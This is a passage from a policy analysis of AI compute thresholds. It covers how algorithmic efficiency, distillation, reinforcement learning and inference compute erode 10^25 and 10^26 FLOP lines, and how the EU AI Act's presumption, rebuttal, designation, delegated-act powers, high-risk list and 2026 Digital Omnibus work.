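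| Yearly efficiency gain (k) | Needed after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Years until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (low end, 2012–2023) | 5.6 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 |
| 2.8 (central estimate, 2012–2023) | 3.6 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 2.2 |
| 5.3 (high end, 2012–2023) | 1.9 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 1.4 |
| 10 (invented) | 10^25 | 10^23 | 10^21 | 1.0 |

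Even at the central estimate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take less than 5 × 10^24 in late 2026, which is also below the EU's line of 10^25. To keep covering the same abilities, officials would have had to cut the threshold by almost two-thirds every year. The calculation assumes a constant k and uses accuracy at predicting text as a stand-in for the abilities that worry regulators, though those abilities may improve faster or slower.

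Progress seems to have sped up since. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's records of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that this loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict how loss falls as developers add computation, would suggest a slowdown. k cannot be calculated from this finding alone, because loss also falls when developers use more computation or better data. But the finding does make the 2012–2023 figures a doubtful guide to 2026. Heim and Koessler had thought the link between compute and risk might weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

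In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. A law that relied on 10^26 alone would therefore have missed some of the most capable models of 2026 while covering Grok 3, which was by then well over a year old.

McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, which makes it harder to know how to fix the threshold. If the models in question used 9 × 10^25 operations, halving the threshold would cover them again, but if they used 2 × 10^25 it would not. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25. McCandlish also did not explain how the company counts operations, and different methods can give very different totals. The statement casts some doubt on the forecasts of model counts too, because they were based on training runs continuing to grow.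 If leading developers can advance the frontier without crossing 10^26, fewer models may cross it than the forecasters expected, which would make the threshold less useful.

### Computation that the total leaves out

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, shows how much a model's compute total depends on what is counted. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of training text for a small model with 40 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 6 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^24 operations. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^25, roughly eight times as much. The small model is well below the EU's line if the developer counts only its own training, but above it if the developer also counts generating the text, as the EU's Act requires. Neither total includes the compute used to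 train the large model, from which the small one got much of its ability.

Reinforcement learning causes a similar difficulty. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to high scores. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, reasoning that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They acknowledged that later improvements of all kinds could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

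That advice is now outdated because developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning. A model that used 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 6 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning is below 10^26 on Heim and Koessler's count but above it if both stages are included.

The third kind of computation happens after training. A model can produce better answers by reasoning longer or making many attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 20 tries on average will solve it at least once in 50 independent tries about 92 percent of the time, although this helps only if someone can recognize the right answer. If the model has 400 billion parameters and writes 10,000 tokens on each try, all 50 tries take about 4 × 10^17 operations, which is 250 million times less than 10^26.

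Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that the thresholds in the American order and the EU's Act do not cover the computation a model does when it is used. Ansari thinks a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 when it can do more computation before answering. Better counting would not solve this, because users decide how much computation to use after the developer has released the model. Regulators would have to supervise use as well as training. Ansari reviews 20 ways of doing so and finds commercial technology already in service for 15 of them, but rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

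### A cheap first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for danger. They would use it only to choose which models to examine more closely, and would base the developer's obligations on the findings, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also proposes. They think the alternatives come too late for this first step, because tests of dangerous abilities need a finished model and a model has no users to count until it is released. Precautions could also start at the threshold, as long as developers could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

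The article in Transformer makes the same case from the point of view of small companies. Measuring danger directly, as some critics want regulators to do, would require testing every new model, and thorough tests are slow and expensive. A compute threshold spares start-ups that expense. The article suggests setting the threshold above GPT-4 and below the next models. Developers would test every model above it, and if the tests found nothing dangerous, officials would raise the threshold for the next generation.

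This plan depends on the most capable language models being the ones with the most training compute. In 2024 it was fair to say that they consistently had been, but McCandlish's disclosure suggests that this no longer holds. If a model below the threshold can be more capable than an older one above it, officials who keep raising the threshold may raise it past the models they most need to test. The article anticipates part of this problem. It suggests counting reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use, or adding any model with abilities similar to those above the threshold, though it calls the last option "a bit of a fudge".

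Ball objects that companies treat computation as a cost. Bank regulators can use assets as a threshold because banks generally want to grow, but AI developers want the same results from less computation, with or without a law. A threshold gives them another reason to use less. Ball cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. The general point has held up better than this example. The difference in parameters overstates the saving in training compute, which also depends on how many tokens the developer used and how much of the network each token passed through.

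Heim and Koessler reply, in effect, that it is hard to evade the threshold by using less computation, because with a given algorithm, less computation produces a weaker and therefore less dangerous model. This is true of a company that stops a training run early to stay below the line. It is less reassuring over several years, because the algorithm changes.

Ball also argues that updating the threshold cannot fix it. If officials keep raising it, it will cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller ones reach the same abilities soon afterwards with less computation. If they leave it alone, it will eventually cover much of the industry. Heim and Koessler do not dispute that there are reasons to move a threshold both up and down, and the Transformer article leaves the long-term direction open. An agency with the power to amend the number still needs to know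 whether it should look for new dangers at the frontier, which favors raising the threshold, or monitor a known danger as it spreads, which favors lowering it. The order required Commerce to update its definition "as needed" without specifying which of these purposes the updates should serve.

The two sides are closer on what should happen above the threshold. Ball would accept reporting requirements for the largest training runs but objects to using compute to trigger regulation of the models themselves. The 2023 order mainly imposed reporting duties on developers of general-purpose models. With duties this light, a threshold that covers too many models does little harm, but one that covers too few can still leave the government unaware of models it wanted to know about, and it may take the lack of reports as reassuring.

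Officials would also have trouble noticing if the reports were wrong. Heim and Koessler list as an advantage that outsiders, such as companies that rent out computing power, could verify a developer's total. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that neither the United States nor the EU has set up an independent technical way to do this, and that both have relied on developers' own figures.

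### Measuring distance from the frontier

Kumar and Manning compared fixed thresholds with a relative one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. They expected the relative threshold to cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number above a fixed threshold would rise each year. A steady number is attractive for an agency with limited staff. But one company's training run would set the threshold for everyone. If the largest run so far took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If another company then used 5 × 10^27 operations to train a disappointing model, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and a better model trained with 10^26 would no longer be covered. Regulators would also have to know the size of the largest run, which its developer might prefer to keep secret.

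A line based on performance avoids this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits for developers of frontier systems, which it defines as general-purpose AI that is at most a year behind the best performance. At the older rates of progress, this would have been close to Kumar and Manning's line. If computation grew fourfold a year and algorithms became 2.8 times more efficient, the effective computation behind the best models grew about 11-fold a year, so a model trained with a tenth of the leader's computation was almost a year behind. But if a developer finds a much better method and matches the leader with a hundredth of the computation, its model falls outside Kumar and Manning's threshold even though it easily meets Brundage and colleagues' definition.

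Such a definition is harder to apply in advance. Somebody has to choose the tests that measure the state of the art, and a company near the boundary will prefer tests on which its model does badly. The company also cannot be sure before training whether its model will end up within a year of the best, so it may not know that it has duties until the model exists. By then it is too late to give the notice of planned training runs that the 2023 order required.

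## The EU's 10^25 presumption and the Commission's power to amend it

Under the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong to the Act's upper tier, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". That threshold is a tenth of the American one and about half of what outsiders estimated for GPT-4. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must amend it when necessary for it to reflect the state of the art, whereas the American order told officials to update its threshold without naming a purpose.

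All providers, meaning companies that put a model on the EU market, must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must document the model. Providers of upper-tier models must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. These duties began on August 2, 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

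### The test behind the number

Under the current text, which the Commission's help desk publishes as *Article 51*, a model belongs in the tier if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced models. This standard is open and relative, since the bar rises whenever someone releases a better model. The Commission confirms in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that the phrase does not refer to any fixed level of ability.

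The 10^25 threshold is a shortcut to that test. Above it, the law presumes high-impact capabilities until the provider shows otherwise.

The 10^25 FLOP presumption is becoming a poorer match for the legal test it stands in for. Under a strict reading of that test, only a few models at a time can match the most advanced. Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, in a count that probably dates from mid-2025 and treats variants of a model as one. Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The Commission reads the test more loosely, asking whether a model is "amongst" the most advanced, but even that wording fits a group of 100 poorly.

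### Notice, rebuttal and designation

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation used for training before the main training run starts. Notice may therefore be due months before the model exists. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep counting, because later training of the same model adds to the total.

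The provider may argue, along with its notice, that the model poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and under the guidelines its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. This evidence can include benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. The Commission also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. It does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a model safe, because the provider still has to maintain those safeguards and check that they work.

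The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments, and Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision. If the Commission agrees with the provider, the model leaves the tier on the day the provider is notified. The Commission can return the model to the tier if the facts change or turn out to have been wrong.

For models below the line, the Commission can use designation. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

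- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
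- the number of registered end users

The European Commission notes in its advice on AI agents that autonomy or tool use can decide whether a model enters the systemic-risk tier. Reach can matter too, so a model that isn't exceptionally capable might enter the tier because half of Europe's businesses depend on it.

A provider may ask the Commission to reassess a designation once six months have passed, and may ask again six months after each refusal. Each request must give reasons that have arisen since the last decision. The arrival of much better models from competitors would presumably qualify.

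Legislators combined a standard that defines the tier with a numerical threshold that determines which providers must notify the Commission. Decisions about individual models can add a model below the threshold to the tier or exclude one above it.

### Two models that the number gets wrong

Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that performs as well as the best in the world. Company B uses older methods and 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train an ordinary model.

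The presumption does not apply to A's model, but the general test does. The Commission considers a model to be in the upper tier as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute, so A may have all the tier's duties from the start. Yet A does not have to notify anyone, because the guidelines currently require notification only when a model's compute crosses 10^25 or a provider makes a very large modification to a model already in the tier. A also has no official way to check whether its model meets the test until the Commission adopts benchmarks for high-impact capabilities.

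The Commission therefore has to find A's model, perhaps after the scientific panel alerts it, and designate it. Under the guidelines, the duties for a model designated under Annex XIII start on the day the provider learns of the decision. A year later, the frontier may have advanced, and A can ask the Commission to lift the designation.

A's total is also uncertain, because the Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent. A developer could honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 when the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. The true figure is certain to be below the threshold only if the estimate is below about 7.7 × 10^24.

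B must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold. It can submit mediocre benchmark results and ask to leave the tier, but it must comply with every duty while it waits, and its use of three times the threshold compute will count against it. If the Commission refuses, B is worse placed than A, because the right to a reassessment after six months covers only models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII. The Act has no equivalent procedure for a model that entered the tier through the presumption, even if the model was advanced at the time and later became ordinary.

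Moving the number would change which company has to act:

| Presumption begins above | Model A: 8 × 10^24, frontier ability | Model B: 3 × 10^25, ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | Provider must notify and would probably fail to rebut | Provider must notify and may rebut |
| 10^25 (current) | Commission must find and designate it | Provider must notify and may rebut |
| 10^26 | Commission must find and designate it | Outside, unless the Commission designates it |

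Raising the threshold tenfold would spare B some trouble but do nothing about A. Lowering it would bring A under the presumption, along with many more companies like B.

### Changing the count without changing the number

The Commission has already shaped the threshold considerably through its nonbinding guidelines. It consulted the public between April 22 and May 22, 2025, and published the final guidelines on July 18. Neither Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, could veto them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission enforces these rules and will follow its own reading unless a court corrects it.

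Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. If a provider generates 100 artificial training samples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the compute used to produce all 100. It may leave out failed experiments, safety tests, the training of separate models that score the model's answers, and the original training of a larger model that it distils into a smaller one. It may also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible artificial data, because nobody can reliably tell such data from other public text.

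This last exception could determine whether a model is above the threshold. In the distillation example given earlier, the small model is above it only because its total of 2.24 × 10^25 FLOP includes the compute used to generate its training text. If that text is public, the total under the guidelines' wording is 2.4 × 10^24, well below the threshold. The exception reduces the same model's total by a factor of about nine, which matters to this company almost as much as a tenfold increase in the threshold would.

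The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission generally treats it as one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate that compute, and the original model was in the upper tier, the threshold is a third of 10^25. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) stresses that the underlying test, a "significant change" in the model, still depends on the individual case.

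A proportional threshold makes sense because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute. Oddly, though, a company can use up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify a model trained with 6 × 10^25 without normally becoming a provider, while a company that uses 1.1 × 10^25 to train a new model falls under the presumption. The Commission concedes that few modifications reach the one-third threshold today and describes the rule as forward-looking.

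The Commission also created a threshold that legislators had left out. The Act defines general-purpose models only in words, so the Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The Commission changed the proposed figure after the consultation because it decided that some of the small research models used to set it were not typical of what the Act should cover.

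### How the Commission can amend 10^25

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, when necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. Legislators gave two examples of developments that might require this. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if the tier is meant to cover only the most advanced models.

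"Shall" makes this a duty, but "when necessary" lets the Commission judge when the duty arises, which makes it hard to enforce in court. In 2015 Sweden won a case in the EU's General Court, which found that the Commission had unlawfully failed to adopt a delegated act on criteria for chemicals that disrupt hormones. The law in that case set a deadline of December 2013, which the Commission had missed. Article 51(3) has no deadline, so a government that wanted to sue would first have to show that an update had become necessary.

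Under Article 97, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, the Commission's power lasts five years from August 1, 2024. It then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. The Commission must report on the power at least nine months before the period ends, so by about November 2028.

Before changing the number, the Commission consults experts from the member states and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. Once it adopts the delegated act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by three months under Article 97. Parliament can block the act with a majority of all its members, and the Council with a qualified majority, but neither can rewrite it. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, though delegated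 acts already in force would remain in force.

These checks are stronger than the ones Congress had over supercomputers, where the committees could only read a report and wait. The process is also much faster than ordinary legislation. A draft published in January 2027 could take effect in about May, or August with the extra time, while the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

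### What the treaty reserves for legislators

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets a constitutional limit on the Commission's power. Legislators can delegate the power to amend only "non-essential elements" of a law, and they must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. If 10^25 were an essential element, Article 51(3) could not give the Commission the power to amend it, however clearly the article was worded.

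The Court of Justice had drawn a similar line long before that article existed. In *Köster* (1970) it accepted that legislators need to settle only the basic elements of a subject and can leave the details to an executive body. It explained what those elements are in 2012, when it annulled rules for sea patrols that the Council had adopted under a power to add detail to the EU's border code. The rules allowed border guards to stop and search ships and take the people on board to another country. The Court held that choices requiring legislators to weigh conflicting interests are essential, and it attached importance to the effect on fundamental rights.

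The closest parallel to a compute threshold is the EU's limit on car exhaust emissions. Legislators had limited emissions of nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars to 80 milligrams per kilometer. When the Commission introduced road tests in 2016, it let cars emit up to 2.1 times that limit for the first few years. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in 2018 the General Court ruled that the limit was an essential element that the Commission had no power to change. The Court of Justice set this ruling aside in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case, and it did not decide whether the Commission could change the limit.

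A tenfold change to the compute threshold may be lawful even though a factor of 2.1 was too much for the exhaust limit. The exhaust limit was the obligation itself, and legislators had never authorized the Commission to alter it. The compute threshold only starts a presumption. Legislators gave the Commission power to amend it, stated the purpose, and kept the definition of high-impact capabilities and the providers' duties in the Act. As the example of the two companies shows, moving the threshold mostly changes who has to produce evidence, while the legal test for the tier stays the same.

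However, one can reasonably argue that choosing the number resembles the political choice that the Court described in 2012, because it means weighing public safety against the cost to companies. Few companies will volunteer that they have high-impact capabilities, and the Commission cannot examine every model, so in practice the number determines which companies have the heaviest duties. Article 51(3) adds to the doubt because it refers to thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2, although paragraph 1 contains no number. If this wording allowed the Commission to rewrite the general test, the delegation would be much easier to challenge.

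A dispute over vacuum cleaners suggests that a tenfold change to the threshold is better judged by whether it serves the legislators' purpose. The Commission had based energy labels on tests with empty dust containers. Dyson, which makes bagless machines, argued that these tests were a poor measure of the energy vacuum cleaners use in people's homes. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that providing information about consumption during use was an essential aim of the law, and the General Court annulled the labelling rules the following year. The Commission could choose how to measure consumption, but its method had to serve that aim.

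By that reasoning, the size of the change matters less than the evidence for it. A rise to 10^26 would probably be lawful if models between the two numbers no longer ranked among the most advanced. That would be hard to show, because McCandlish disclosed that some of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP. If several of the world's best models were no longer presumed to have high-impact capabilities, the threshold would not reflect the state of the art. With a tenfold cut to 10^24, many models would be presumed to have frontier abilities they lack.

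Whatever the evidence, the Commission could hardly use its power to amend thresholds and supplement benchmarks to abolish the right to rebut or drop the compute presumption entirely. It has more freedom over designation, because Article 52(4) separately lets it specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII.

### An unused power

As of early December 2026, the Commission has not adopted a delegated act to change the 10^25 threshold, and there is no public sign that it has proposed one. The threshold is still the one legislators agreed on in 2023.

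France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. A rise to 10^26 would bring the EU into line with California. The Commission intended to brief national governments on its plans in September 2025 at a meeting of the AI Board, where they coordinate on the Act. That meeting moved to late October, according to Bertuzzi's *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back* (2025).

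In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although dozens more models were about to cross it. That summer, EU legislators amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which gave the Commission new delegated powers on other subjects but left Article 51 unchanged.

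The Commission has looked for alternatives to compute. Its in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, assembled a pool of experts to advise on how to classify models. In the guidelines, the Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one for now, and says it may use benchmarks in future to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Using benchmarks would help most with models like A's, which cannot be identified by the compute threshold. Dealing with the threshold before the criteria therefore delays the more useful half of the work.

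Critics can fairly say that a power is of little use if its holder goes more than two years without using it. The best defense of the delay is that it is unclear whether the threshold should go up or down. Raising it would have taken some frontier models out of the presumption in 2026, and lowering it would have added many ordinary ones. Meanwhile, rebuttal and designation can correct individual errors. But that defense depends on having enough staff to make the decisions. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If 100 providers submit notifications and a third of them contest their classification, the unit will have little time left to search for strong models below the threshold.

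Lobbying is a more serious worry, because a company or government has to persuade only one institution instead of the whole legislature. Article 51(3) gives some protection, because it does not recognize easing the burden on French or German companies as a reason to raise the threshold. The Commission would have to show that a higher number matched the technology better. Parliament could also veto an increase it considered a favor to industry. But a veto can only block a change, so it does not help if the threshold becomes too high because algorithms improve. The companies that benefit then need the Commission only to do nothing, and neither Parliament nor the Council can order it to adopt an update.

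Providers have some reason to complain that they cannot plan when the test depends on their competitors' models, the number may change and the Commission can withdraw its guidelines. The scrutiny period gives them at least a few months' warning of a new number, unless both institutions agree early not to object. A delegated act could also include a transition for existing models. The general test offers no such warning. A company in A's position can enter the tier without crossing any published line, and leave it because someone else released a better model. An official set of benchmarks would reduce that uncertainty more than a new compute figure.

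Whatever threshold the Commission sets, it relies largely on companies to report their own compute totals. In November 2026, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify these reports, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission can demand information from providers and evaluate their models itself. But because companies are allowed a 30 percent margin of error and need not count several kinds of compute, one close to the threshold has considerable room to decide whether it falls above or below it before anyone checks.

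## The EU's list of high-risk uses

The AI Act also has a tier for "high-risk" AI systems, meaning finished products rather than the models inside them. A system's purpose determines whether it belongs in this tier, regardless of computation. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether it runs on a frontier model or on a small program trained on a laptop. Its provider will have to manage its risks, check the training data, keep logs and make sure people can oversee it. The Commission can amend the list of purposes by delegated act, but that power covered almost none of the changes legislators wanted in 2026.

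### Two routes and an exemption

The European Commission's *Article 6* gives two routes into the tier. One is through products such as medical devices and toys, which have their own EU safety laws, listed in Annex I. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside body's approval before sale. The other route is Annex III, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which lists 25 uses in eight areas:

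- biometrics, such as emotion recognition
- critical infrastructure, such as safety components in the electricity supply
- education, such as grading students or detecting cheating in exams
- employment, such as filtering job applications or deciding on promotions
- essential services, such as credit scoring or pricing life and health insurance
- law enforcement, such as judging how reliable evidence is
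- migration and border control, such as examining visa applications
- justice and democracy, such as helping judges apply the law or influencing how people vote

A system on this list is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision, and also meets at least one of four conditions. The conditions are that it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A tool that checks whether a teacher's grades depart from the teacher's usual pattern could meet the third condition. The law firm Freshfields cites converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, so software that only puts résumés into a standard format could be exempt. If the software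 also scores the applicants, it is probably profiling them, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exemption. They must document their reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the documents to national authorities on request. This is much more lenient than the procedure for models above 10^25 FLOP, whose providers must carry out every duty until the Commission accepts their arguments. If a provider wrongly exempts its hiring software, the software stays out of the high-risk tier until an authority notices.

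The Commission can amend the four conditions by delegated act. It may add or change a condition if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that the list covers harmless systems, and it must delete one if similar evidence shows that the deletion is necessary for protection. No amendment may reduce the overall level of protection.

### What the Commission may add or remove

Under Article 7, the Commission may add a use to Annex III, or change one, if two conditions hold. The use must fall within one of the eight areas, and its risk must be at least as great as that of the systems already on the list. To judge the risk, the Commission has to consider:

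- the system's purpose
- how widely people use it or are likely to
- the kind and amount of data it processes, especially sensitive personal data
- how autonomously it acts, and whether a person can override it
- any harm it has already caused, or serious concerns about harm
- how severe the harm could be, and how many people or which groups it could affect
- whether people depend on the result and cannot realistically opt out
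- whether they are vulnerable or have much less power than the system's user
- how easily someone could correct or reverse the result
- the likely benefits
- how well existing EU law already prevents the harm or offers redress

The Act doesn't specify how to weigh these criteria or which of the 25 entries a new use has to match. The choice of entry matters because a system that catches students cheating is presumably less dangerous than one that assesses asylum claims. When the Commission considered cameras that detect traffic offences, it compared them with the existing law enforcement entries and decided that they posed less risk. If it always compares new uses with entries in the same area, they will be harder to add in areas where the existing entries are very dangerous.

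The Commission can add a use to the list more easily than it can remove one. To remove a use, it must find that the system no longer poses any significant risk and that the deletion would not reduce the overall level of protection under EU law. Suppose exam-monitoring software improves and wrongly accuses only a tenth as many students as before. If those remaining accusations are still a significant risk, the software stays on the list, even if it has become much less dangerous than every other entry.

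A career-advice program that steers unemployed people toward some occupations and away from others arguably falls outside both employment entries, because it neither selects candidates for an employer nor manages anyone's work. But it clearly concerns employment, so the Commission could add it to the list after showing that the risk was comparable. A companion chatbot for lonely teenagers seems to belong to none of the eight areas, unless it recognizes emotions, which would already make it high-risk. Only Parliament and the Council could add a ninth area to cover it, even if there were strong evidence of harm.

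### The first yearly review

Article 112, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to consider every year whether to amend Annex III and the Act's list of banned practices, for as long as it holds its delegated powers. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also report on whether to add areas to Annex III or widen existing ones. It must evaluate the Act as a whole by August 2029 and every four years after that, and assess the Act's enforcement by August 2031. The Commission must propose legislation if necessary, but none of these reviews changes the law by itself.

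The first yearly review was due in August 2025. The Commission missed that date and later told a member of Parliament to expect the review in April 2026, according to Bertuzzi's *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (2026). The Commission published the review on May 20 as *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (European Commission, 2026). The report proposed no change to Annex III.

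The Commission had asked national governments, and most thought it too early to amend the list. It had also held a public consultation that drew 547 responses. About a fifth of the respondents wanted the list to include more uses, broader uses or new areas. The Commission described a substantial number of the others as content with the list, but that number included people who had skipped the question. It also reviewed 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in an OECD database, which drew mostly on news reports. About 30 percent deserved a closer look, and roughly a third of those, or some 380 incidents, probably belonged to one of the eight areas. A "considerable number" of these did not clearly match any listed use. Many involved political disinformation, which falls within the area of democratic processes but may not be covered by that area's entry on influencing voters.

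The Commission chose to keep monitoring these cases, along with companion chatbots, debt collection, tenant screening and insurance other than life and health. It argued that other EU laws already covered part of the danger, and that it needed experience with the high-risk rules before it could identify gaps. The second argument is reasonable for a law that has barely started to apply, but it also means that whenever the rules are delayed, the Commission must wait longer for the evidence it needs to amend them.

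The review found one probable gap in the bans. Two prohibitions cover AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, but the Commission concluded that neither covered systems that make sexual deepfakes of real people or child sexual abuse material. Those systems harm the people they depict without manipulating them into doing anything. The Commission has no delegated power to change the bans, so it could only propose legislation. Lawmakers and governments had already been pushing for explicit bans in March, during talks on a different set of amendments.

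### The Digital Omnibus

Those talks concerned the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission had proposed on November 19, 2025. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the technical standards for complying with them were late, and many countries were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise companies. The Commission wanted the duties to begin six months after it confirmed that enough standards and guidance were available, but no later than December 2, 2027.

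Parliament and the Council accepted the delay but refused to let a Commission announcement trigger the duties. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), starts them on December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products, delays of 16 and 12 months. Companies can plan around fixed dates more easily than around an announcement that might come at any time, but the Commission cannot start the duties early if the standards are ready.

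The legislators also changed several matters that have nothing to do with dates:

| Matter | Who can change it | What the Omnibus did |
|---|---|---|
| Uses within the eight areas | Commission, by delegated act | Nothing |
| Conditions for the exemption | Commission, by delegated act | Nothing, though it shortened the registration form |
| The eight areas | Parliament and Council | Nothing |
| Banned practices | Parliament and Council | Added sexual deepfakes made without consent and child sexual abuse material |
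| Start dates | Parliament and Council | Postponed the high-risk duties |
| Definition of a safety component | Parliament and Council | Narrowed it |
| Product laws in Annex I | Parliament and Council | Moved machinery to a separate part of the list |

Article 97 lists every provision that the Commission may amend or supplement by delegated act, and those in the last four rows of the table are not among them. Legislators could hardly have delegated the bans, because the treaty reserves that kind of political choice for them. The start date has lasting effects, though it looks more technical. A system that is on the market before the duties begin stays free of them until its design changes significantly, and according to the Omnibus, selling a single unit in time is enough. A company that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies for years. Only systems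 meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

The new definition of a safety component excludes software that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger people. A program that shortens the wait for an elevator would normally not count as high-risk, but one that stops the doors from closing on someone still would. Most of the Act's duties no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law by delegated act, and these must apply by August 2, 2028.

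Legislators thus decided which law governs machines and left the details to the Commission. They also told it to specify, by August 2, 2027, where other product laws protect people well enough to replace some of the AI Act's duties. Both tasks have a deadline, so a government could sue the Commission over a delay more easily than it could over the 10^25 threshold.

The process took just over eight months. Negotiators had hoped to agree in late April 2026, but a dispute over Annex I delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a provisional deal on May 7. Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The Council approved it on June 29. The law entered into force on July 27, six days before the original duties would have begun.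 It set December 2, 2026 as the start date for the new bans.

A delegated act can take about seven months, so ordinary legislation was nearly as fast here. But the legislators had a strong reason to hurry, because without an agreement the duties would have started before companies had standards to follow. A proposal to add a new area to Annex III would have no such deadline.

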